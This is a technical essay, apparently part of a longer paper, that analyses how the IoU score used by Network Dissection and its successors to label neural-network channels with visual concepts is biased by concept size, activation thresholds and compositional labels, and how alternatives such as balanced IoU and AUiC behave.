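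By contrast, a score can have an equal chance level and still meet the exact-label requirement. For example, the correlation between the two masks does both, with each pixel counted as 1 inside a mask and 0 outside. It is 0 on average for unrelated masks, and in the example it falls from 1 to 0.71 whether the label has half or twice the right number of pixels. However, it gives different scores to equally skilled channels. The three channels with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 get 0.85, 0.36 and 0.12.

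| Score | Equal maximum | Equal chance level | Equal skill | Exact label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | no | no | no | yes |
| IoU divided by its ceiling | yes | no | no | no |
| Loevinger's *H* | yes | yes | no | no |
| Balanced accuracy | no | yes | yes | hardly, if a rare concept's label is too narrow |
| Correlation | no | yes | no | yes |

Gösgens and colleagues prove that no score with an equal chance level can also be turned into a distance by a linear transformation. IoU can, because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two masks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This is useful when the annotations are imperfect. For example, the two outlines of a wing that Cheng and colleagues compared had an IoU of 0.81 with each other, so a channel's IoU with one outline can differ from its IoU with the other by at most 0.19. A score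 with an equal chance level lacks this guarantee, at least in its simple form.

### Detecting a concept or describing a channel

Since equal skill and a strict test of labels exclude each other for rare concepts, one has to decide which matters more. People who call IoU biased and people who defend it may simply be asking different questions. The argument that it is biased runs as follows:

1. The question is whether a channel distinguishes locations that show the concept from locations that don't.
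2. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate answer this question.
3. Coverage depends on which images the researchers collected, and not on the channel.
4. A score that changes with coverage while both rates stay the same is therefore partly a measure of the dataset.

The argument for the defence starts from a different premise:

1. The question is whether a label tells a reader where the channel is active.
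2. A reader who relies on the label expects activity wherever the concept is present and nowhere else.
3. If two channels have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the rarer concept accounts for a smaller share of its channel's activity.
4. The label of the rarer concept is therefore a worse description, and a lower score is correct.

Both arguments seem to me valid, and the disagreement lies almost entirely in the first premise of each.

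Oikarinen and colleagues draw the same distinction. In what they call the classification view, the channel is a classifier for the concept. In the simulation view, which they adopt, the label is a prediction of the channel's activity, and a good label approximates the function from inputs to activations.

The case for detection is strongest when the mix of images is arbitrary or likely to change. Broden combines five collections made for other purposes, so we can learn little about the world or the network from how often ice rinks appear in it. As shown above, doubling the dataset with images that lack the concept cut one channel's IoU from 0.15 to 0.08, although the channel's behaviour stayed the same. The airplane channel that Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied had an IoU of only 0.09 but still recognised airplane photographs in another dataset. The third premise is the weak point, because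 the false-alarm rate also depends on the images. If a channel for ice rinks is also active on white tablecloths, adding images of restaurants with white tablecloths raises its false-alarm rate.

When the aim is to describe a channel, the best case for IoU is an example from Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), *Selecting a classification performance measure*. A system flags 99% of fraudulent card transactions and passes 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of those it flags are legitimate. A channel with the same rates, for an equally rare concept, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.99 and an IoU of 0.09. Its label would be wrong at ten of every eleven locations where it is active, so IoU is the more informative score here. But a description, too, holds only for a particular mix of images. If the concept were more common in the dataset, the same label would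 describe the channel better.

Even so, the descriptive view doesn't justify every effect of size on IoU. An unrelated label explains nothing about a channel, whatever the concept's size, so there is no reason for a large concept to score six times as high as a small one. The ceiling also depends partly on the activation threshold researchers choose. The grass channel above can't exceed an IoU of 0.1 at its current threshold, but with a lower one it might be active on most of the grass. Supporters of both views can therefore accept an equal chance level, but they disagree about equal skill.

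Network Dissection combines description and detection. It describes a channel by picking the best of about 1,200 labels, and it makes a claim about detection when it calls the channel a detector and counts detectors across networks. Hand and colleagues argue that a measure should match the aim of the research, which suggests scoring the two steps separately. Another option is to report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the concept's coverage together, since IoU, precision and balanced accuracy can all be calculated from them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* partly does this by also reporting the average sizes of the label masks, the activation masks and their overlap. However, Hand and colleagues warn that using several measures may not produce a ranking, because one candidate can score better on one measure and worse on another.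 A method that gives each channel a single name therefore still needs a rule for choosing it.

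## How the threshold and combined labels change the bias

The activation threshold sets how much the activation mask covers, and this determines whether IoU favours large or small concepts. A high threshold leaves a small mask, so very large concepts score badly, as do very small ones. A low threshold gives large concepts high scores even if the channel is unrelated to them. Researchers can also change the size of the concept mask by combining several concepts into one label.

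### A fixed share of active locations

A detector is possible only for concepts whose coverage falls between *ca* and *a*/*c*, where *a* is the active share of the mask and *c* is the cutoff. With a 0.5% mask and a cutoff of 0.04, this window runs from 0.02% to 12.5%, and both ends scale in proportion to the mask size. The table shows the window for larger masks, with the ceiling and the chance level for a concept that covers 0.1% of the dataset and one that covers 20%.

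| Active share | Window | Ceiling, 0.1% concept | Ceiling, 20% concept | Chance, 0.1% concept | Chance, 20% concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02% to 12.5% | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.04% to 25% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.2% to 100% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0010 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.8% to 100% | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.111 |
| 100% | 4% to 100% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.200 |

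These figures assume that IoU is computed over the same images for every concept. Bau and colleagues did not do this in 2017, but they did in 2020, when they used a segmentation model to mark every concept on the same images.

The 2020 version uses a larger active share, 1%, which raises the ceiling for an average colour from 0.055 to 0.11. To pass the cutoff, a channel now needs 39% of its active locations to show the colour instead of 74%. For a concept that covers 0.03% of the dataset, the ceiling falls from 0.06 to 0.03, which is below the cutoff, so the concept can no longer have a detector. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, Bau and colleagues found channels for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. It is hard to say how many of the colours were found because of the larger active share, since the images and the source of the annotations had also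 changed.

Freiesleben finds the 0.04 cutoff surprisingly low and objects that it is unexplained. It is low for a concept about as large as the mask, but it is the highest possible score for a concept at either end of the window. The cutoff also becomes less informative as the mask grows. The chance level is always below *a*, so an unrelated channel isn't expected to reach 0.04 while its mask covers less than 4% of the dataset. With a 5% mask, the chance level for the 20% concept is already 0.042.

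### A free threshold

If the method tries every threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest IoU for a concept, the maximum score is 1 for every concept, because the mask can be made as large or as small as the concept. But the lowest threshold makes the channel active everywhere. The intersection is then the whole concept and the union is the whole dataset, so the IoU is *p*, the concept's coverage, and the concept can't score below that.

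With a free threshold, an unrelated channel scores at least 0.2 on a concept that covers 20% of the dataset and about 0.001 on one that covers 0.1%. The first score is 200 times the second, compared with about six times when a fixed threshold limits the mask to 0.5% of the dataset. Every channel would pass the 0.04 cutoff for every concept that covers more than 4% of the dataset. For the 20% concept, the lowest possible score with a free threshold is eight times the highest possible score with the fixed one.

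A real match also has to beat this floor before it makes any difference to the score. From the formula for IoU in terms of the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*, a mask scores higher than an always-active one only if

$$h>p+f(1-p)$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.02, this requires a hit rate of about 0.02 for the 0.1% concept and 0.22 for the 20% concept. A channel that detects a fifth of a large concept with few false alarms gets the same score as one that detects nothing.

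The problem comes from using IoU to choose the threshold. Losch and colleagues also search over thresholds, but with a different score, which the next section covers. A third option is to choose the threshold with another measure and then compute IoU at that threshold.

### The threshold in GAN Dissection

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, took this route for networks that generate images. They compared each channel with a segmentation of the picture that the network produced, and chose a separate threshold for every pair of channel and concept:

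$$t_{u,c}=\arg\max_t\frac{I(\text{activation}>t;\ \text{concept})}{H(\text{activation}>t,\ \text{concept})}$$

*H* is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about whether a random location lies in each of the two masks. *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing whether the location lies in one mask reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio *I*/*H* is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 for identical ones. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate set of images to avoid overfitting.

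An always-active mask carries no information about anything, so this rule avoids it. Take a concept that covers 30% of the dataset and a channel that is informative mainly at its highest activations:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | IoU | *I*/*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.054 |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.011 |
| Always active | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Choosing the threshold by IoU would mean having no threshold. Using the information ratio instead gives the high threshold, at which the channel's IoU is 0.19.

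The rule removes the ceiling, because a channel that follows a concept perfectly at some threshold gets an IoU of 1 whatever the concept's size. It doesn't equalise the chance level. For an unrelated channel the ratio is close to 0 at every threshold, so small accidents decide which one wins, and the resulting IoU can be anywhere from about 0 to *p*. Large concepts still have more room for high accidental scores. Two channels with equal hit and false-alarm rates at their chosen thresholds also still get different scores if one concept is rarer. (Mutual information has a further quirk: a channel that is active everywhere except on the concept gets a ratio of 1. Its IoU is 0, so it does not get the wrong label.)

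Scores under this rule aren't comparable with those from a fixed mask. One channel in a network that generates dining rooms reached an IoU of 0.34 with tables, and one in a living-room network reached 0.29 with sofas. With a mask fixed at 1%, a score of 0.34 is possible only for concepts that cover between 0.34% and 2.9% of the image area, and tables probably cover more than that in dining rooms. In 2020, Bau and colleagues returned to the fixed 1% mask for both generators and classifiers.

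### Dividing the activations into ranges

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* replaces the single threshold with five activation ranges. Its algorithm groups a channel's non-zero activations into five clusters of similar values, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest value in one cluster. A range's mask contains every location whose activation falls within that range. The algorithm then searches for the best label of up to three concepts for each range.

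Two of the paper's scores are precision and hit rate under other names, and together they give the relative sizes of label and mask: precision divided by hit rate is the label's area as a multiple of the mask's. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, the averages are as follows:

| Activations | IoU | Precision | Hit rate | Label area ÷ mask area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
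| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.8 |

The last column is approximate because it divides one average by another, particularly for the highest activations, where precision varies a lot between channels. Even so, the typical label is within a factor of three of the mask's size in every row. The paper similarly notes that the highest range has a mask wider than the top 0.5% and labels that belong to slightly bigger concepts.

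Labels for the lowest activations have three times the IoU of labels for the highest, but they are the least informative. Many are unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across channels. Untrained networks get such labels in all five activation ranges, so the paper calls them default labels and calls a range that gets one "unspecialized". In ResNet18, 93% of the lowest ranges were unspecialized, compared with 37% of the second-lowest and none of the top two.

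The chance level accounts for this pattern. If the activations in the lowest range are unrelated to the label, precision equals the label's coverage and the hit rate equals the mask's coverage. The label would then cover about 54% of the dataset and the mask about 34%, and an IoU of 0.27 is roughly what two unrelated masks of those sizes would get. The average over all five ranges is 0.15, nearly twice the score for the top 0.5%, but the paper acknowledges that the two lowest ranges raise this average.

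An appendix to the paper tests the threshold more directly. It widens the mask from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50% in steps and records which kinds of label 100 channels receive. Wider masks bring more colours and narrower ones more objects. This looks like an effect of size, but the paper rejects that explanation for three reasons:

1. A lower threshold also increases the overlap with small concepts, and their IoU should approach 1 sooner than that of large ones.
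2. Colours and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways.
3. Masks of the same size taken from the lowest activations instead of the highest give a different mix of labels.

The first argument is mistaken, because a lower threshold also enlarges the union. As the mask grows to fill the dataset, IoU approaches the concept's coverage, which is close to 0 for a small concept. The second argument seems to confuse size with coverage. An object may fill as much of an image as a colour does, but the average colour occurs in about 120 times as many of Broden's images as the average object. The third argument is a good one, because size alone can't produce different labels for masks of equal size. Channels probably do respond to different things at different levels of activation, though mask size could also affect their labels.

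### Labels that combine concepts

Mu and Andreas let a label join concepts with OR, AND and NOT. "Water OR river" covers everything either concept covers, so it is at least as large as the larger concept. AND keeps only the locations that show both concepts, and AND NOT removes from the first concept any locations that also show the second. The search starts from the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the labels reach a set length. The activation mask stays the same, so the search can improve IoU by making the label larger or smaller.

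A short calculation shows when it will do so. Suppose a label has *i* locations in common with the activation mask and their union has *u*. An added piece brings *δ* new hits and *ε* new extras, which are label locations where the channel is inactive. The IoU changes from *i*/*u* to (*i* + *δ*)/(*u* + *ε*), which is an increase if

$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}>\mathrm{IoU}$$

Adding a piece raises the IoU if the piece's ratio of hits to extras is higher than the current IoU, and removing a piece raises it if the ratio is lower. When the IoU is 0.05, adding a piece with one hit raises it as long as the piece has fewer than 20 extras.

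Adding a second concept with AND can raise the IoU when the label is much larger than the mask and lower it when they are the same size, even if the second concept is equally informative in both cases. The grass channel from earlier has a mask covering 0.5% of the dataset, a concept covering 5% and an IoU of 0.1. If a second concept, such as a shade of green, is present on half of the grass, and that half contains 70% of the channel's activity, then combining the two reduces the label to 2.5% of the dataset and the overlap to 0.35%, and the IoU rises to 0.35/2.65 = 0.13. Suppose another channel has the same mask size, but its concept also covers 0.5% and the channel hits half of it, which gives an IoU of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. If a second concept again keeps half of the label and 70% of the overlap, the IoU falls to 0.175/0.575 = 0.30.

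Shrinking a label at random lowers the IoU in both examples, because it removes hits and extras in proportion. The search needs some real difference in the channel's activity, but a modest one is enough when the sizes are far apart. *GAN Dissection* provided smaller labels more simply, by adding the top, bottom, left and right half of each object to the list of concepts.

Adding a concept to a label can raise its score even when the channel is unrelated to that concept. In an unrelated part of the dataset, the channel is active on a share *a* of the locations, so the ratio of new hits to new extras is *a*/(1 − *a*). With a 0.5% mask the ratio is 0.005, and an unrelated addition helps only a label that scores less than this. With a 34% mask, the estimate for the lowest range above, the ratio is 0.52. The IoU of two unrelated masks stays below 0.34 on average, so each additional colour raises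 the score. For such a channel, the best three-concept label is the union of the three concepts that together cover the most, as in "black OR blue OR grey".

Longer labels can still be better descriptions. Network Dissection labels one channel "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. When Mu and Andreas allow ten concepts, the label joins bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places and excludes football fields, and the IoU rises to 0.17. The concepts are so similar that the obvious reading is that the channel detects sports fields. But the search cannot distinguish a group of similar concepts from a group of unrelated ones. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels with labels of up to ten concepts, they judged that 31% were active for at least some unrelated concepts.

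The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Part of that increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer labels can still choose shorter ones. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) therefore compared single concepts with three-concept labels on detection accuracy, which the search had not maximised. This score is the share of images containing the label in which the channel's mask overlaps it at all.

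| Network | Three concepts score higher on IoU | Three concepts score higher on detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% of channels | 43% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 43% |

In three of the four networks, the single concept was the better label for more than half of the channels. Makinwa and colleagues then used detection accuracy to decide when to stop adding concepts, and 245 of ResNet-18's 512 channels kept a label of one concept. This result casts doubt on the benefit of longer labels, but concept size also affects detection accuracy. The measure doesn't count activity outside the label, so a channel that is active everywhere gets a perfect score. It also counts any overlap as a detection, and overlap is more likely with a concept that fills most of the image.

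Mu and Andreas also applied their method to a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero, so the active share could be far larger than 0.5%. Of the seven neurons in the main text, they mark the one with the highest IoU, 0.586, as "unclear". Its label applies to almost any pair of sentences whose first sentence contains a noun, with exceptions for a few words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" in the second. A label that applies to nearly every input has an IoU of about the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so a neuron that is active on most inputs can easily get a high IoU.

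### The best possible combination

A search that keeps only ten candidates, or five in some later work, can miss the best label. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* describes a method that can't, for a given maximum length. It rests on a finer division of the overlap and the extras:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{I^U+I^C}{N+E^U+E^C}$$

*N* is the number of active locations, *I* counts the hits and *E* the extras. The superscript *U* (unique) marks locations that show exactly one annotated concept, and *C* (common) marks those that show several. The distinction matters because the operators treat the two kinds differently:

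| Operator | Unique locations | Common locations |
|---|---|---|
| OR | keeps those of both concepts | keeps those of either concept |
| AND | removes all of them | keeps only those that both concepts share |
| AND NOT | keeps those of the first concept | removes those that the second concept shares |

The algorithm can calculate the result of a combination exactly from the counts for its parts at unique locations, but it can only set limits at common ones. In an example from the conference slides for the paper, "dog" and "white" each have two common hits, so "dog OR white" has between two and four, depending on how many coincide. The algorithm uses these limits to calculate the highest and lowest IoU that each line of search can still reach, then discards every line whose highest value is below another's lowest.

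For labels of up to three concepts from Broden, where annotations often overlap, the results are as follows:

| Network | Usual search misses the optimal label | Average IoU in these cases, usual search | Average IoU in these cases, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% of channels | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT, in which 26% of labels differ from the optimal one. For DenseNet161, the share was 33% with a broader range of high activations. These percentages include labels that have the same IoU as the optimal one but arrange the concepts differently. Such labels account for 27% of the differences in DenseNet161 and 17% in ResNet18. Where the labels differ, the average gain is only about 5 to 7%.

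A small gain in IoU can change what a label means. For one channel, the usual search returns "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, and the optimal label is "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. The optimal label is larger because it includes sinks of every colour.

IoU still depends on size under an optimal search. The new formula equals the old one, and the ceiling and the chance level apply to any label mask, however many concepts went into it. The optimal label best balances extra hits against extra area, so it depends on the threshold in the same way as a single concept does. It also depends on the length limit. The paper notes that with no limit, the highest achievable IoU would approach 1, so a high score for a long label may be due more to the number of concepts allowed than to the channel.

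## Averaging the IoU of the concept and of its background

If a method chooses thresholds by IoU, large concepts get high scores from masks that cover everything. Losch and colleagues therefore search for thresholds with a different score. They treat the background, meaning all locations without the concept, as a second concept, and compare it with the locations where the channel is inactive. The score is the mean of the two IoUs:

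$$\text{balanced IoU}=\frac12\left(\frac{i}{a+p-i}+\frac{1-a-p+i}{1-i}\right)$$

The first fraction is the ordinary IoU. The second divides the number of locations outside both masks by the number outside at least one. In the 6-by-6 grid from the first section, 26 locations lie outside both masks and 32 lie outside at least one, so the background's IoU is 26/32 = 0.81. The concept's IoU is 0.4, so the mean is 0.61. Losch and colleagues call this score mIoU, a name that segmentation researchers normally use for the average IoU over all the classes in a dataset.

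### What the background term does

Let *e* be the number of errors (misses and false alarms together) as a share of all locations except the hits. The background's IoU equals 1 − *e*, so

$$\text{balanced IoU}=\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{IoU}-e}{2},\qquad e=\frac{a+p-2i}{1-i}$$

When both masks are small, *e* is close to 0, and balanced IoU is roughly IoU rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1. The two-pixel example that Losch and colleagues use to argue for the correction is such a case. In an image of 112 by 112 pixels, balanced IoU is 0.67 for the two-pixel annotation and 0.995 for the 200-pixel one, compared with 0.33 and 0.99 for IoU. Balanced IoU halves the gap between the two annotations, but it also halves the range of the scale.

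The term makes a difference for large concepts. For the earlier channel, which covers 0.5% of the dataset and is active twice as often on a concept as overall, IoU ranks a concept that covers 20% of the dataset above one that covers 0.1%. Balanced IoU reverses the order, scoring the large concept 0.40 and the small one 0.498. The channel misses nearly all of the large concept, and those misses raise *e* to 0.2. The correction therefore lowers the scores of poor matches with large concepts but hardly raises the scores of matches with small concepts.

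### A threshold for each channel and concept

Losch and colleagues choose the threshold separately for every pair of channel *k* and concept *c*, and then give the channel the concept with the highest score:

$$\theta^*_{k,c}=\arg\max_\theta\ \text{balanced IoU}_{k,c}(\theta),\qquad c^*=\arg\max_c\ \text{balanced IoU}_{k,c}(\theta^*_{k,c})$$

The previous section described a channel for a concept that covers 30% of the dataset. IoU was highest for that channel when it was active everywhere. Balanced IoU picks the high threshold instead:

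| Threshold | IoU | Background's IoU | Balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Always active | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Never active | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

An always-active mask scores *p*/2 and an empty one (1 − *p*)/2, so neither extreme can score above 0.5. An unrelated channel can't be expected to either. With *i* = *ap*, IoU is at most *e* for any two coverages, because

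$$(a+p-2ap)(a+p-ap)-ap(1-ap)\ \ge\ 3ap\left(1-\sqrt{ap}\right)^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A score above 0.5 therefore has a clear meaning, which a score above 0.04 in Network Dissection lacks. Below 0.5, the chance level still depends on coverage. At its best threshold, an unrelated channel scores about 0.50 on a concept that covers 0.1% of the dataset, 0.40 on one that covers 20% and 0.33 on one that covers half. Chance thus favors small concepts here, whereas it favors large ones under IoU with a free threshold.

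A search over thresholds can also pick a value that works only within a narrow range. Losch and colleagues measure this with a stability score, which compares a channel's average balanced IoU over all thresholds with its best. In a late layer of their network, stability is 0.099 for the original channels and 0.947 for channels forced to output only 0 or 1. The second figure is high almost by construction, because every threshold between 0 and 1 gives such a channel the same mask.

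### From channels to a layer

To rate a whole layer of *K* channels, Losch and colleagues count the channels whose best balanced IoU, *m*ₖ, reaches a cutoff ξ. They do this for every cutoff from 0.5 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve. They call it AUiC, for "Area Under inspectability Curve":

$$\mathrm{AUiC}=\frac2K\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[m_k\ge\xi]\,d\xi$$

The integral is simpler than it looks. A single channel counts for every cutoff between 0.5 and *m*ₖ, so it adds *m*ₖ − 0.5 to the area, or nothing if *m*ₖ is below 0.5. Summing over channels gives

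$$\mathrm{AUiC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,2m_k-1)$$

AUiC is thus an average over channels, and the shape of the curve doesn't affect it. A layer with ten channels at 0.6 gets 0.2, and so does a layer with two channels at 1 and eight at 0.5. The number of distinct concepts doesn't affect it either, so a layer whose channels all detect the sky perfectly would get the top score of 1.

In the formula above for balanced IoU, each channel contributes 2*m*ₖ − 1, which equals IoU − *e*. For small masks, this is almost the same as the plain IoU. In the two-pixel example, the contributions are 0.33 and 0.99, the same values that Losch and colleagues set out to correct.

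### Equal skill and weak channels

The three equally skilled channels, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, get these scores:

| Concept coverage | IoU | Balanced IoU | Contribution to AUiC | Balanced IoU of an empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.4995 |

Balanced IoU reduces the spread from 0.79 to 0.37, and AUiC raises it again to 0.72. For the rarest concept, a channel that finds 90% of the concept scores lower than one that is never active. The search would then try higher thresholds, where there are fewer false alarms. If none of them scores higher than the empty mask, the search switches the channel off.

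Losch and colleagues' formula gives every channel a label, however low the score. With balanced IoU, this pushes weak channels toward tiny concepts, instead of the large ones that IoU favoured. At its high threshold, the channel for the 30% concept has a precision of 81%, but its balanced IoU is only 0.46. An empty mask scores more than that on any concept that covers less than 7.9% of the dataset, as most of Broden's concepts other than colours probably do. The channel therefore loses its label to a rare concept that it may never respond to.

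AUiC avoids this particular error because a channel below 0.5 contributes nothing, whatever its label. Withholding labels from all channels below 0.5 would also help, but a rare concept can pass 0.5 on very little evidence. Suppose a concept covers 0.01% of the dataset, a channel's highest activations also cover 0.01%, and the overlap is 2% of each mask. The balanced IoU is 0.505. At a lower threshold, the same channel might be active on a fifth of a concept that covers 20% of the dataset, and on 2% of the locations without that concept. Then 71% of its active locations show the large concept, but that concept scores 0.501, so the channel gets the rare concept's label. In a search over hundreds of concepts, each with its own threshold, there are many chances for a 2% overlap to occur by accident.

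### Later versions of AUiC

In at least one line of research, removing the cutoff has lasted better than the balanced score. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, look for combinations of channels that each respond to one concept. They learn the combinations without annotations, label them with Network Dissection and rate the whole set with two scores derived from AUiC.

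The first score, S¹, differs from AUiC in three ways. It uses plain IoU, because Network Dissection does; it lets the cutoff run from 0 to 1; and it doesn't divide by the number of detectors, so that sets of different sizes can be compared in absolute terms. By the same argument as for AUiC, the integral reduces to the sum of the detectors' IoUs. Twenty detectors with an IoU of 0.05 therefore count as much as one perfect detector. The second score, S², counts distinct labels at each cutoff, which is equivalent to summing the best IoU for each label. Unlike AUiC, it takes the variety of labels into account, so a layer that detects only the sky can score at most 1.

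Neither score includes the background term, so the correction for concept size is lost. However, Doumanoglou and colleagues choose each label on one set of images and compute its IoU on another, which guards against accidental matches with rare concepts. Losch and colleagues' formulas use a single dataset for the threshold, the label and the score.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses S¹ and S² with plain IoU. It also reports an "mIoU", but there the term means the average IoU over all detectors. For the 512 channels of a ResNet18 layer, S¹ is 34.61, or 0.068 per channel, consistent with the reported mIoU of 0.07. A reader who mistook 0.07 for a balanced IoU would conclude that the channels were far worse than inactive ones.

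### Channels trained on known concepts

Losch and colleagues compared the two scores on the trained channels described earlier. These belong to PSPNet, a network that segments street scenes, in which they replaced the 4,096 channels of a late layer with 70 new ones: 59 for parts, such as hair or a car's wheel, and 11 for materials. They trained these channels on annotated images while the rest of the network stayed fixed. Afterwards they adjusted only the later layers, so the concept channels kept what they had learned. For the four channels they show, the table adds the labels by balanced IoU to those by IoU:

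| Trained concept | Two best labels by IoU | Two best labels by balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| Lampshade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
| Foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

The labels in the last column are better because the trained concept is always among the top two, whereas with IoU it never is. Losch and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reduced effect of concept size.

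However, the trained concept ranks first in only two of the four rows. In the other two, the top concept is "person", which covers a much larger area than hair or feet. This need not be an error, since a channel trained to detect a concept may not detect it well. If the hair channel is also active on faces, those locations are false alarms for "hair" but hits for "person", and the broader label may describe the channel better. Four channels are also too few to estimate an error rate, and the shorter workshop paper by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, shows the same four.

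A more serious problem is that the two columns seem to differ in more than the score. Because *e* can't be negative, IoU is at least 2*m* − 1. A balanced IoU of 0.55 with hair therefore requires an IoU of at least 0.10, or 0.09 allowing for rounding. But in the IoU column, hair ranks below "painted", which scores 0.06. The lampshade channel has a similar discrepancy, since its IoU with "shade" must be at least 0.15 at the threshold selected using balanced IoU. So the IoU column must come from other thresholds, or from another way of combining the images. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, may be due to the threshold search. Checking this would require computing both scores on the same masks.

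A second comparison has the same limitation, because it also tests the full method against Network Dissection with its fixed 0.5% threshold. Losch and colleagues annotated 100 street scenes with 40 labels and tested four channels of another network, which they had trained on arms, eyes, ears and backs. Their method labelled the eye and ear channels "head" and the other two "torso". Network Dissection labelled the ear channel "torso" and the other three "leg". "Head" is the closest available label for eyes and ears, because the 40 labels include neither. The labels do include "arm", but their method still gave the arm channel the label of a larger neighbouring part.

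### Whether channels for small concepts are scarce

IoU gave the hair channel the label "torso", so a lack of labels for small concepts doesn't prove a lack of channels for them. Still, ordinary networks may have few such channels. In the ResNet18 layer mentioned above, Network Dissection found detectors in 414 of the 512 channels, of which 269 had scene labels, 107 object labels and only 11 part labels. The score's bias could explain why there were so few part labels, but so could the network's task, which was to recognise scenes. Door handles and noses are of little use for that.

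Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used a different measure to study the question. They tested 105 parts of 16 kinds of object on a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects. For each channel and part, they trained a regression that turns a peak in the activation map into a box around the part. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.4. They rated the boxes by average precision (AP), which is high only if a detector finds most instances with few false alarms. Even when they combined several channels, only 34 of the 105 parts exceeded an AP of 30%.

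AP rose with the part's size relative to the object, with a correlation of 0.7. A horse's torso reached 72.3% and its ear 6.6%. Because the regression adjusts the size of the box, the coarseness of the activation map matters less here than in Network Dissection. This looks like good evidence that networks learn fewer small parts, but the results for single channels in the first and fifth layers show that AP has a size bias of its own:

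| Part | Best channel in layer 1 (AP, %) | Best channel in layer 5 (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle's body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Horse's torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| Bicycle's wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| Person's hair | 3.9 | 30.6 |
| Horse's ear | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Channels in the first layer respond to edges and colours, and none of them can recognise a bottle. But the inputs are images cropped to the object, and a bottle's body fills most of the crop, so a box of roughly the right size is nearly always correct. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues themselves note that the regression enlarges the first layer's detections to fit large parts. The increase from layer 1 to layer 5 is a better sign of learning, and it is largest for heads and wheels, which are fairly small. For ears and feet there is little increase, so the shortage seems real for at least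 some of the smallest parts. (The study left out parts that averaged 15 pixels or less in width and height.)

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that networks learn the parts that help them recognise the object. They measured each part's usefulness by blacking it out and recording how far the network's score for the object fell. This drop had a correlation of 0.65 with AP, but also one of 0.87 with the part's size, as expected, since a larger part means a larger black area. Calculating from the three pairwise correlations, the correlation between usefulness and AP is only about 0.12 when size is held constant, while that between size and AP is about 0.36 when usefulness is held constant. Wheels and heads fit the explanation well, but across all parts it is hard to separate usefulness from size with these data.

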